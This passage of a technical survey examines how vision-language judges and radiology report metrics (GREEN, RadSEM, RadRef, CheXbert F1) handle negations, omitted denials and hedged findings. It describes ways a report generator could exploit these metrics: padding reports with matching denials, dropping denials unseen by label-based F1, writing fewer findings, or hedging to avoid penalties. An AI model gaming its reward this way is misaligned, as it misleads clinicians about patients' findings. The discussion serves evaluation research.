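With a at 0.922, an accuracy of 72.7% requires q to be about 0.77, so Qwen2-VL-72B seems to have taken the negation into account in about three quarters of the questions. If it had always ignored the negation, it would have scored 7.8%.

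The formula also fits a pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in some model families, where accuracy on negated questions fell as models grew and then rose again among the largest. If a model takes account of "not" only 20% of the time, improving its plain answers from 70% to 90% lowers its accuracy on negated questions from 38% to 26%. Better vision keeps lowering that accuracy until the model also gets better at reading "not". Zhang and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

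These models are old by now, but smaller ones have only caught up with the best of them. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, report 70.6% on NegVQA for Qwen3-VL-8B and 73.2% for LLaVA-OneVision2-8B. They also tried telling models to remove the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option. This helped InternVL3-8B but lowered the score of the small Qwen3-VL-2B from 51.0% to 29.8%. Guessing gives 50%, so the smaller model probably answered the positive question and then often failed to switch. When a judge gets separate positive questions, as in NegT2IBench, software makes the switch, so this error can't occur.

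Cai and colleagues' method gives the model a template of the question, such as "Which X is not Y?", and a one-sentence strategy that the model worked out from similar examples. It raised InternVL3-8B's score from 65.1% to 79.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B's to 75.5%.

Another 1,000 questions, written by a language model, express negation without using "not", "no" or "without". On these, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.5% with a plain prompt and GPT-4o scored 56.6%. The questions also differ from NegVQA's in other ways, so the wording may not fully explain the low scores. Still, a judge that handles "without a lamp" may not handle "a desk that lacks a lamp".

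### Seeing things that are not there

With a positive question such as "Is there a lamp?", the judge doesn't have to interpret "without". But if the generator followed the prompt, the correct answer is "no", and vision-language models tend to answer "yes".

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer "no" to questions that contain one false detail. When the question asked only about one missing object, InternVL3.5-14B correctly answered "no" about 80% of the time on one set of images and 58% on another. As more true details were added to the question, its accuracy fell to about 20% and 15%. These results suggest that, when an image has no lamp, "Is there a lamp?" is more likely to get a correct answer than "Is there a wooden desk by the window with a small brass lamp on it?"

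In a multiple-choice version, a model had to answer both a true question and its altered counterpart correctly, which guessing achieves 4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 75.7% of the pairs about several objects on the first set of images. On questions that assumed a false attribute, it scored 58.2% on the first set and 49.6% on the second. Xiao, Kim and colleagues tested false details rather than negated wording, but a judge faces the same kind of question whenever it checks that something is missing.

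On the NegT2IBench labels, when an image respected a negated statement, VQAScore marked the statement as violated 58.7% of the time, even with positive wording. The figure was 33.7% for InternVL3.5-38B and 19.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Such errors lower the reward for images that did what the user asked.

### Short denials against detailed answers

Vision-language models can also judge texts about an image, such as captions or answers to questions. A developer could use one to compare two X-ray reports. The model may favor the more detailed text, whether or not the image supports the added detail.

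*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measures informativeness bias. An answer is more informative the more explanations, facts or examples it adds to a minimal reply. The bias is the judge's rate of agreement with people when they preferred the more informative answer, minus its rate when they preferred the less informative one. On one set of comparisons, the bias was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Making the answers equally long reduced it to 44.6 and 33.7 points, so length explains only a small part of it.

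One of their examples resembles a denial. The question asks for a park's name, which isn't visible in the picture. One answer correctly says so, while the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although when asked the question directly, the same model correctly said that it couldn't tell.

"No pleural effusion" is a very short reply. A false report of a small effusion that describes its side and its effect on the lung is much more informative in this sense, so a biased judge might prefer it. This is an inference, because Zou and colleagues measured the bias on general questions about images. The bias also matters little for image generators, because their judges compare different pictures for one fixed prompt.

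Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether such mistakes come from misperceiving the image. They changed a visible detail in correct answers, such as a color or a number of objects, while keeping the reasoning plausible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of all cases, it also got the detail wrong when asked about it directly. In the other 16.4%, it identified the detail correctly but still misjudged the answers. Asking a model whether there is an effusion may therefore work better than asking it which report is better. Training on altered answers lowered the error rate of a different 7-billion-parameter judge from 23.5% to 14.3%.

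### Newer and larger models

The judges in NegT2IBench are all open models with at most 38 billion parameters. A search found no tests of current frontier models as judges of negated requirements. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models as judges that scored answers about images from 1 to 10. They replaced the image with a black rectangle and measured how far the score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. A drop from 9 to 7 counts as 0.25, because the score could have fallen by 8. They also tried an unrelated image.

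| Judge | Drop with a black image | Drop with an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

All three models reasoned before answering. GPT-5.1 deducted less than a third of the available points even when the answer described a different picture. Such a judge could hardly be trusted to check whether a lamp is missing, even if it understands "without" well. The other two results show that this isn't a general limit of large models, so a developer would have to test the specific judge it plans to use.

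Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, tested more recent models, but as caption writers. The models had to describe which safety measures were missing from a scene, such as a guard on an angle grinder or a nearby fire extinguisher. GPT-5.4 mentioned 34.7% of the missing objects on the reference list, Gemini 3.5 Flash 37.0%, Claude Sonnet 5 45.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 45.4%. Most of the missing objects they named were correct, with precision between 75% and 92%. These models would probably do better as judges, because a judge's prompt specifies what to look for, while a caption writer has to identify the missing objects without that help.

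## Reversed, omitted and unmentioned findings in report scoring

Metrics that compare a generated report with a reference report never receive the image, so their handling of denials needs separate tests. Suppose the reference contains "No pleural effusion". A generated report that contains "Pleural effusion" reverses the finding, and a doctor may plan to drain fluid that isn't there. A generated report that doesn't mention effusions omits the denial. Scoring software that mistakes an unmentioned effusion for a denied one can't detect this omission.

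### Reversed findings

One way to test a metric is to insert errors into a correct report and measure how far the score falls. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) had a language model add one, two or several errors to chest CT reports, mostly by swapping left and right or reversing a negation. They then scored each altered report against the original. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 even with several errors. The F1 score based on RadGraph fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40 with one, two and several errors, and GREEN, which uses a language model to count clinically significant errors, fell by 0.08, 0.13 and 0.61. Sharma and colleagues did not independently check the inserted errors.

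A drop of 0.02 would be enough for GRPO if the reports in a group differed only in that error. But they also differ in wording, which can change the score more than a reversed finding does. Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, measured both effects on reports of lumbar spine MRI scans. Reversing negations lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, the same amount as replacing words with synonyms. Superficial changes to the report's structure lowered it by 11.5%, while naming the wrong vertebrae lowered it by only 5.3%.

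These figures may exaggerate the problem. Palau and colleagues plot the drops separately for two sizes of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, so they seem to have altered the reference reports and compared them with reports that MedGemma generated. If a generated report was already wrong about a disc, reversing the statement in the reference would make the two reports agree. MedGemma detected disc problems at individual levels of the spine little better than chance, so this could have happened often, and even a perfect metric might then have shown only a small drop. Some of the synonyms are also doubtful. They treat "disc protrusion" as a harmless rewording of "disc bulge", although radiologists use the two terms for different conditions.

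Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, avoid the first problem by comparing altered reports with their own originals. They took 2,448 hospital reports on X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, translated into English, and made five versions of each:

1. The report is reworded with the same meaning.
2. One abnormal finding becomes normal.
3. Two abnormal findings become normal.
4. All abnormal findings become normal.
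5. Every statement is reversed, so normal findings also become abnormal.

A good metric should give each version a lower score than the one before. Metrics that count shared words often fail at the last step. ROUGE-1 scored the fully reversed report above version 4 in 61% of cases, and BLEU-1 did so in 65%.

In an invented example, the reference report is "Small left effusion. No pneumothorax." Version 4 would be "No effusion. No pneumothorax", which leaves out "small" and "left". Version 5 would be "No small left effusion. Pneumothorax." It gets both findings wrong, but a metric that counts single words gives it a perfect score because it contains the same five words as the reference.

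Yang and colleagues also used 599 sets of sentences from a test by the developers of RaTEScore, a metric that extracts medical terms from two texts and compares the terms as vectors. Each set contains an original sentence, a rewording and a version with the opposite meaning. A metric succeeds if it scores the rewording higher than the opposite, and a tie counts as a failure.

| Metric | Neighboring versions in the right order | All five versions in the right order | Rewording scored above the opposite |
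|---|---|---|---|
| RadSEM | 95.0% | 81.9% | 99.7% |
| RaTEScore | 70.5% | 22.4% | 62.4% |
| BLEU-1 | 63.4% | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| GREEN | 55.7% | 5.3% | 98.0% |
| ROUGE-L | 52.2% | 2.5% | 47.3% |

RadSEM is Yang and colleagues' own metric. GPT-5 splits both reports into sentences with one finding each and pairs the sentences that agree. It must not pair two sentences that can't both be true, such as "effusion" and "no effusion", even if their wording is similar. Fixed code then computes one F1 score for abnormal findings and another for normal ones, and combines them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

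The five-version test favors RadSEM because Yang and colleagues split the reports by the metric's own rules before altering them, and GPT-5 also wrote the altered reports. On the 599 sentence sets, which come from another group, GREEN does almost as well as RadSEM.

GREEN recognized the opposite of a single sentence 98% of the time, but it scored the reworded report above the one with a single reversed finding in only 54% of cases. Yang and colleagues call 54% close to chance, although some of the other 46% may be ties. A developer who tests GREEN on isolated sentences would therefore overestimate how reliably it detects a reversed finding in a full report.

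GREEN still agreed best with clinicians in the study by Sharma and colleagues, though only two reviewers took part. On 175 reports where the metrics disagreed most, its correlation with the clinicians' ratings was 0.70, compared with 0.53 for RadGraph F1 and between 0.26 and 0.35 for the general text metrics.

### How long lists of normal findings dilute an error

GREEN's formula may explain part of its weak result on full reports. If m is the number of matching findings and e the number of clinically significant errors, the score is

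GREEN = m / (m + e).

GREEN also counts normal findings as matches. A generated report that misses an effusion but matches two normal findings scores 2/3, or 0.67. With 18 matched normal findings, the same omission gives a score of 18/19, or 0.95. GREEN therefore has a length bias, because each error lowers the score less when the two reports share more normal findings.

In one chest X-ray example from Yang and colleagues, two of the altered report's 21 statements are reversed. GREEN's formula, applied to those statements, would give 19/21, or 0.90. RadSEM gives 0.81 because it scores abnormal findings separately, and the altered report misses two of the six in the reference. With only one reversal, GREEN's formula would give 0.95, so miscounting one finding in the reworded version could hide the difference between the two versions.

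If GREEN is used as a reward, a generator can partly make up for a missed effusion by adding routine denials that are also in the reference. A report with no errors scores 1 however few findings it matches, so leaving a denial out of such a report does not lower its score unless the language model counts it as a significant omission.

RadSEM does penalize an omitted denial, but only slightly. In the same X-ray example, an otherwise perfect report would lose 0.003 points for omitting one normal finding and 0.07 points, about 20 times as much, for reversing it. It seems right to penalize a reversal more, but RadSEM gives every normal finding the same weight. Omitting "No pneumothorax" after a catheter placement lowers the score no more than omitting that the rib cage is symmetrical.

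Scores based on labels may miss dropped denials. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa et al., 2026) evaluates generated chest CT reports with a common method, in which software labels each report for 18 abnormalities and an F1 score compares the labels with those of the reference. F1 counts abnormalities present in both reports and those present in only one, but not those absent from both. If the software treats an unmentioned abnormality as absent, a generator could delete every denial without changing its F1.

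### When an empty report wins

In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) tested how metrics score a report that contains no findings. For 150 chest X-rays, they compared this empty report's score with that of a report by MAIRA-2, a public report generator. The table shows how often the empty report scored higher, with ties counted as half. The last column shows how often each metric agreed with radiologists in a separate test of which of two reports had fewer errors.

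| Metric | Empty report wins | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% | 45.1% |
| RadGraph F1 | 6.7% | 65.3% |
| GREEN | 10.7% | 73.9% |
| CheXbert F1 | 21.0% | 59.3% |
| RadRef | 30.7% | 73.1% |
| CRIMSON | 54.7% | 76.9% |
| BERTScore | 90.7% | 57.5% |

The ideal rate isn't zero, since a report full of false findings is worse than no report. No one has measured how often MAIRA-2's reports were that bad, so the table can't show which metric came closest to the ideal. BLEU-4's 1.0% doesn't show that it is a good metric, because an empty report shares almost no wording with the reference.

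The table shows that a metric's agreement with radiologists doesn't predict how it scores an empty report. CRIMSON, which also uses a language model to compare reports, agreed with radiologists most often, yet it scored the empty report above MAIRA-2's in more than half the cases. A generator trained on CRIMSON might therefore learn to report fewer findings.

RadRef, Schwartz and colleagues' own metric, needs no reference report. A vision-language model estimates from the X-ray the probability p that each of up to 69 findings is present, and a language model records whether the report states, denies or doesn't mention it. The score treats these as forecasts of 1, 0 and ½. A forecast q has an expected squared error of

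p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

For an unmentioned finding, this is always 0.25. RadRef gives points for doing better than that:

| The report | Points | If p = 0.02 | If p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the finding | p − 0.75 | −0.73 | 0.05 |
| Denies the finding | 0.25 − p | 0.23 | −0.55 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the X-ray almost certainly shows no pneumothorax, "No pneumothorax" earns 0.23 points and a report that omits it earns none. RadRef then weights each finding by its relevance to the reason for the X-ray. It squares the relevance ratings, which run from 0.1 to 1, so a denial that answers the doctor's question can count up to 100 times as much as an irrelevant one. This weighting addresses the catheter case, unlike RadSEM's equal weights.

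The full metric ranked the radiologist's report above MAIRA-2's 66.5% of the time. Without a separate state for unmentioned findings, this fell to 48.6%, about chance. However, counting the findings stated in each report gives 56.8%, so even the full metric isn't far ahead of a very crude rule.

RadRef also depends on the vision-language model's estimates. It gave 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports a negative score, which means it rated them below an empty report. The share of negative scores differed by about 15 percentage points between two vision-language models, so misread X-rays may explain many of them.

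RadRef detects omissions well, but in the tests with radiologists, an omission meant a finding that the report should have mentioned and didn't. In Schwartz and colleagues' own study, the readers counted only findings visible on the X-ray, so they would not have counted an omitted statement that a finding was absent. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well RadRef detects omissions of that kind.

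### Training with a checker that never receives the X-ray

In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) studied how the treatment of findings left off a checklist affects both training and the measurement of its results. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. The model can mark each finding as present or absent and add a side and a short note, or leave it out. A separate checking model then decides whether the checklist supports one sentence from a report. The checking model never receives the X-ray, so any information from the image has to reach it through the checklist.

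The sentences come from matched pairs of Stanford X-rays. In each pair, the labels that the CheXpert labeler extracted from the reports match on 11 findings and differ on the one that the sentence describes. For example, "No pleural effusion" is correct for one X-ray and wrong for the other. A checker that ignores the checklist gives the same verdict for both X-rays, so it is right for exactly one of them.

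The Youden index, which dates from 1950 and was designed for diagnostic tests, gives no credit for this:

Y = share of correct sentences accepted + share of wrong sentences rejected − 1.

A checker's index is the percentage of correct sentences it accepts plus the percentage of wrong sentences it rejects, minus 100. A checker that accepts everything scores 0%, and a perfect checker scores 100%. Before training, the checking model accepted 54.0% of the correct sentences and rejected 50.6% of the wrong ones, for an index of 4.6%.

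During training, the checklist model wrote 16 checklists for each X-ray. A checklist earned a reward of 1 if the checking model's verdict matched the label and 0 if it didn't, and GRPO made the rewarded checklists more likely. Before the checking model received a checklist, software put the findings in a fixed order and entered every unmentioned finding as absent. Omitting a finding therefore had the same effect on the reward as marking it absent.

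Vosoughi and colleagues repeated the training three times with different random seeds. The untrained model listed an average of 10.4 findings per checklist, and the three trained versions listed 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9.

### The same checklists, two different gains

Three checkers then evaluated the saved checklists: the checker used in training, an independent one (a small version of MedGemma), and a simple rule that looks up the finding and treats it as absent if the checklist doesn't mention it. On 273 pairs from new patients, the Youden index rose by 12.6 points with the rule, 11.8 with the independent checker, and only 6.6 with the training checker, although the checklist model had been trained to satisfy that checker.

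A likely reason is that the training checker now received the checklists as written, without the added absences. In one example, the checklist contained only a widened middle of the chest and a note that no other abnormalities were visible. Both checking models rejected the sentence "No pleural effusions" because the checklist had no entry for effusion, and both accepted it once the software had entered effusion as absent.

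Rejections of correct sentences, which Vosoughi and colleagues call false alarms, followed the same pattern. On the pairs used during development, the training checker's false alarms rose by 21.1 points for the model that listed the fewest findings, 10.5 points for the next and 4.2 points for the one that listed the most.

Vosoughi and colleagues then gave both checking models the same checklists in the training format, which lists findings in a fixed order and records absences. The table shows how many points training appeared to add to the Youden index.

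| Pairs | Checker | Checklists as written | Training format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training checker | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Development | Independent checker | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| New patients | Training checker | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| New patients | Independent checker | 12.5 | 9.6 |

On the development pairs, the independent checker measured nearly twice the training checker's gain when the checklists were used as written, and about half the training checker's gain when they were in the training format. The checklist model was the same in both cases.

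The evidence that the two checkers respond differently is stronger than the evidence for either change alone. Their responses differed by 6.2 points on the development pairs (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5), but each checker's own change on these pairs could be chance, since both intervals include zero. The added absences accounted for 4.6 of the 6.2 points. The rest came from the fixed order, whose effect could also be chance.

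On new patients, the difference was 7.7 points (interval 2.8 to 12.8). The training checker's change was also clear there, but the independent checker's was not. Vosoughi and colleagues planned the comparison on the development pairs in advance and added the one on new patients later.

### What eight checkers make of a missing entry

To find out how much checking models differ, Vosoughi and colleagues gave the same checklists to six others. The table shows how often each model accepted sentences that deny a finding the checklist doesn't mention. "Correct" and "wrong" refer to the labels.

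| Checking model | Correct denials, as written | Wrong denials, as written | Correct denials, absences entered | Wrong denials, absences entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 1.3% | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.0% | 44.3% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.0% | 49.4% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.0% | 54.4% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (training checker) | 64.0% | 65.8% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
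| MedGemma-4B (independent checker) | 79.0% | 71.8% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.0% | 79.7% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 97.0% | 83.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% |

Acceptance of correct denials ranges from 1.0% to 97.0% across models. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the rates for the three general Gemma models don't follow their order of size. Most models accept correct and wrong denials at similar rates, as expected when the checklist has no entry for the finding. The models differ mainly in their default when information is missing. Each percentage is based on only 100 correct or 79 wrong denials.

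Entering unlisted findings as "absent" makes the checkers agree more, but it doesn't make them much better at telling correct denials from wrong ones. If an X-ray shows an effusion that the checklist leaves out, the software enters "absent", and nearly all the checkers then accept "No pleural effusion". This replaces false alarms with missed errors, which could be more dangerous for the patient.

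Vosoughi and colleagues added a sentence to the checkers' instructions saying that any unlisted finding is absent, but this helped only partly. The training checker partly followed the instruction, the independent checker showed no clear response, and the two still differed by 7.4 points on the development pairs. In another test, the checkers had to quote the relevant entry or reply that the finding was not listed. When the entry was missing, the training checker gave the correct reply 78% of the time. The independent checker never did, and in 42% of these cases it quoted as evidence the sentence it was supposed to check.

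Marking missing findings as "not assessed" is more accurate than marking them absent, but it made the training checker reject more correct statements that a finding was absent. The study counts these rejections as false alarms because the findings are labeled absent. But a checklist that marks effusion as "not assessed" doesn't support "No pleural effusion", so the checker was arguably right to reject that sentence.

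### Complete checklists, and the limits of the study

To discourage omissions, Vosoughi and colleagues ran three further training runs in which they subtracted a quarter of the share of unmentioned findings from the reward. Leaving out six of the 12 findings thus lowered the reward by 0.125 points. All three models then listed all 12 findings every time, and the training checker's false alarms rose less than before. But the Youden index did not clearly improve under any of the three checkers, so the reports became more complete but not clearly more accurate.

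The original training taught the models something about the X-rays. When Vosoughi and colleagues shuffled the trained models' checklists among X-rays with the same kind of sentence, the index under the simple rule always fell. But the learning was narrow. The models marked an effusion on 67% of the X-rays labeled as having one, up from 7%, but also on 47% of those labeled as having none, up from 1%. They almost never marked a pneumothorax. For pneumothorax sentences, all 16 checklists earned the same reward at least 96% of the time, so GRPO had no difference in reward to learn from in those cases.

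An experiment with everyday photographs found no comparable difference between checkers. Two untrained models listed which of 20 objects they saw, and two checking models received the lists with missing objects either left blank or marked as absent. The checkers' responses differed by only 0.7 points, which could be chance. The models had correctly identified the object in question in about 95% of the photographs, which left little room for a difference. The experiment also involved no training.

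All the radiology results depend on labels that software extracted from reports and that no radiologist checked against the X-rays. The new patients also came from the same collection as those used for training. Vosoughi and colleagues had required in advance a gain without a substantial rise in false alarms, as measured by both the rule and the independent checker. When measured by the independent checker, the results did not meet the false-alarm condition on either set of pairs.

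The untrained model checked sentences better without the trained checklists. When it received the sentence and the X-ray together and reasoned step by step, it reached an index of 16.1% on new patients, with 18.6% false alarms. When it used the trained checklists as written, it reached 10.6%, with 55.9% false alarms.

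## Hedged findings and what a score does with doubt

In the checklist experiment, the model could not mark a finding as possible, which radiologists often need to do. Irvin and colleagues report that their labeler marked pneumonia as uncertain in 15,658 Stanford studies and as present in only 4,576. A metric that misreads hedges would therefore misread most of the reports that describe pneumonia as possible or present.

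### What counts as a hedge

A hedge expresses doubt about whether a finding is there. Several other kinds of wording are easy to confuse with it:

| Wording | Kind | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible pleural effusion" | Hedge | There may or may not be an effusion |
| "No pleural effusion" | Negation | There is no effusion |
| "Heart size is stable" | Vagueness | The heart has not changed, but it may have been enlarged all along |
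| "Minimal cardiac enlargement" | Severity | The heart is enlarged, but only slightly |
| "Heart size is difficult to assess" | Poor visibility | This X-ray cannot answer the question |

Irvin and colleagues intended the CheXpert labeler's "uncertain" label to cover both real doubt and vague wording such as "heart size is stable". They found that most of the uncertain labels for an enlarged heart came from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". A metric that uses these labels may therefore fail to distinguish a slightly enlarged heart from a possibly enlarged one.

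### How text mining recorded doubt

NegEx had no output for doubt, but later projects added one. The BioScope annotators marked speculative words such as "may" and their scopes, as they did for negations. In the 2010 i2b2 challenge, research teams had to extract medical problems from hospital notes and sort them into six classes: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical and belonging to someone else. A conditional problem occurs only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness on climbing stairs. A hypothetical one, as in ConText, may develop later. That left "possible" for doubt about the patient's present condition. RadGraph has only a single "uncertain" status.

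All these schemes lose some information. In one example from Rabaey and colleagues, an opacity "may reflect asymmetric pulmonary edema or an infectious process, less likely atelectasis". The radiologist is sure about the opacity and unsure about its cause, but considers atelectasis less likely than the other two. Software with a single "uncertain" status would record all three causes the same way and lose that difference in likelihood.

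### Forty-two phrases in order of strength

Rabaey and colleagues tried to recover the order using Lunguage, a dataset of 1,473 chest X-ray reports from the MIMIC collection with 14,049 annotated findings. A language model listed the hedging phrases for the 2,066 findings marked as tentative, and the researchers kept the 42 phrases it extracted at least ten times. The most common were "or" (373 times), "likely" (239), "may" (215), "suggesting" (74) and "cannot be excluded" (71). The researchers removed words that only described severity, and "difficult to assess", because it concerns visibility.

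They ranked the phrases as follows:

1. They compared every phrase with every other one, 861 pairs in all. Each pair came up ten times, with different example sentences and with the name of the finding hidden.
2. Four language models each chose the sentence in which the finding seemed more certain. This produced 34,440 choices.
3. TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks game players by their match results, turned these choices into a score for each phrase. "Most likely" came top with 43.44 and "less likely" came last with 7.07.
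4. Two radiologists read ten sentences with each of these two phrases and estimated the probability that the finding was present. Their estimates averaged 0.839 for "most likely" and 0.170 for "less likely".
5. An S-shaped curve through these two points converted every other score, μ, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(μ − 24.89))).

A score of 30, for example, becomes a probability of 0.61. Rabaey and colleagues then placed each of the 2,066 findings on the scale by comparing its full sentence with sentences containing the ranked phrases. They used full sentences because context may change the degree of certainty a phrase expresses, as in "probably pneumonia given patient history" compared with "probably pneumonia".

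The results show that a single "uncertain" label can cover very different probabilities. For pneumonia, the estimated probabilities ranged from 0.10 to 0.87 and averaged 0.42. Radiologists hedged pneumonia 214 times, denied it 193 times and definitely affirmed it only 32 times.

These numbers are rough. Only the probabilities for the phrases at the two ends came from people, and the others depend on the shape of the curve. Hiding the name of the finding may also remove relevant information, since a reader may take "possible" to mean a lower probability for a rare finding than for a common one. The probabilities describe what the wording conveys, and nobody checked how often patients described as having "likely pneumonia" actually had it.

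Rabaey and colleagues call this kind of doubt explicit uncertainty. They use "implicit uncertainty" for the doubt that arises when a radiologist leaves findings out. A report may mention heart failure, for example, but not the enlarged heart that usually accompanies it. For 14 common diagnoses, radiologists and other specialists listed the findings they would expect in more than 80% of cases. Software then added these findings wherever a report stated the diagnosis. This added 4,761 findings, about a third of the original number.

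The software adds nothing when a report denies a diagnosis, because "no pneumonia" doesn't mean "no opacity". It also can't determine whether a radiologist checked for a pneumothorax that the report doesn't mention, unless a stated diagnosis implies one.

Each added finding gets the same probability as the diagnosis, which Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. That probability can be badly wrong when the diagnosis is hedged. A radiologist who writes only "possible pneumonia" may have clearly seen an opacity and be unsure only about its cause. If the wording corresponds to a probability of 0.4, the software assigns 0.4 to the opacity as well.

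### What readers take the phrases to mean

Rabaey and colleagues used language models for the ranking partly because earlier researchers had found human ratings unreliable. They cite Hobby and colleagues (2000) and Shinagare and colleagues (2019), who had experts rate such phrases or place them on a scale of certainty and found that answers varied widely between radiologists.

The researchers checked the ranking by having two radiologists, two general practitioners, an internist and an oncologist each judge the same 50 pairs of phrases. On average, they chose the same phrase as the ranking for 78% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The internist agreed with it most often (86%). The two general practitioners agreed 66% and 82% of the time, so profession doesn't explain all of the variation, though with only 50 pairs some of it could be chance.

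The experts' agreement with each other is less clear. Rabaey and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters). With two options, that would mean two experts agreed on at least 86% of the pairs. But the paper also reports a kappa of 0.860 for the four language models, which agreed with each other only about 86% of the time. Agreement at that level gives a kappa of at most 0.73, so the 0.860 looks like the raw agreement rate, uncorrected for chance. If the experts' figure has the same problem, they agreed on only 72% of the pairs.

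Even doctors who rank hedging words in the same order can assign them different probabilities. Two doctors can agree that "likely" is stronger than "possible" while one takes "likely" to mean 60% and the other 90%. If both treat pneumonia only when its probability is above 70%, only the second would prescribe antibiotics for "likely pneumonia".

### Five policies for an uncertain label

Developers who train an image classifier on report labels have to decide how to handle the uncertain ones. Irvin and colleagues compared five policies: ignoring uncertain labels, treating them all as absent, treating them all as present, replacing them with the classifier's own estimates from a first round of training, or training it on "uncertain" as a third class.

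The test set was 200 X-ray studies, each labeled by majority vote of three radiologists. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random case with the finding higher than a random case without it.

| Uncertain labels | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Edema | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
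| Read as absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Read as present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Replaced with estimates | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Kept as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

No policy for uncertain labels is best for every finding. The difference between the best and worst policies was statistically significant only for atelectasis and an enlarged heart. Treating uncertain labels as present worked best for atelectasis, and Irvin and colleagues suggest that this is because phrases such as "may be atelectasis" usually describe what the radiologist thinks is there. Treating them as a third class worked best for an enlarged heart, perhaps because it helps the classifier learn what borderline cases look like.

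For consolidation, reading the labels as present gave the lowest score, although the gap could be due to chance. Radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the labeler then marks both as uncertain. When the panel reviewed the images, it often found atelectasis but not consolidation, so reading both labels as present was often right for atelectasis and wrong for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues write that reading the labels as absent works best for consolidation, but three other policies have slightly higher scores in their table.

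Irvin and colleagues also removed doubt from the test itself by counting a finding as present if a radiologist marked it uncertain but likely, and as absent if uncertain but unlikely. Findings that the reports never mentioned seem to have been counted as absent too, since the published shares of present, uncertain and absent labels add up to 100%.

These experiments concern image classifiers, but a report metric that uses the same labels also needs a rule for uncertain ones. The CheXbert reward in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* has terms only for present and absent findings. When the developers tested the labeler they built for the generator's reasoning, they counted uncertain labels as present.

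In one of the developers' printed examples, the radiologist wrote that small effusions on both sides "may be present", but the generator dropped the hedge and wrote that there are small effusions on both sides. The developers list the effusions among the findings that the generator preserved.

### What a score pays for "possible"

Suppose an X-ray gives a 0.4 probability of pneumonia. A simple score gives the report one point if its pneumonia label matches the truth and none otherwise. The Brier score instead treats the report as a forecast and measures its squared error, so lower is better. RadRef is based on the same squared error. The table shows the expected scores, and "possible" counts as a probability of 0.4 in the last column.

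| Report | Points if "possible" counts as present | Points if "possible" counts as absent | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "Possible pneumonia" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| "No pneumonia" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If "possible" counts as present, hedging and affirming a finding get the same reward, so training on this reward won't help a generator distinguish them. When a patient has a 40% chance of pneumonia, the generator still gets the highest expected reward by denying it. If "possible" counts as absent, hedging gets the same reward as denying. An F1 score would change the size of the rewards, but any two statements with the same label would still get the same reward.

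Leaving hedged findings out of the score creates the opposite problem, because a generator can hedge to avoid being marked wrong. If 90% of the findings it states outright are correct, it can raise that percentage by hedging every finding it has less than a 90% chance of getting right.

Keeping "uncertain" as a separate class doesn't fully solve this either. When RadGraph is used as a metric, a term matches only if its status also matches. If the reference contains "possible effusion", then "effusion" and "no effusion" are equally wrong. A generator also gets the highest expected reward by using the most common wording. If, out of ten radiologists reading an X-ray, five would deny pneumonia, three would hedge and two would affirm it, the generator does best by denying it.

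The Brier score rewards an honest hedge. If the true probability is p and the report states q, the expected squared error given earlier for RadRef simplifies to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero only when q equals p, so the generator scores best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call such a score proper.

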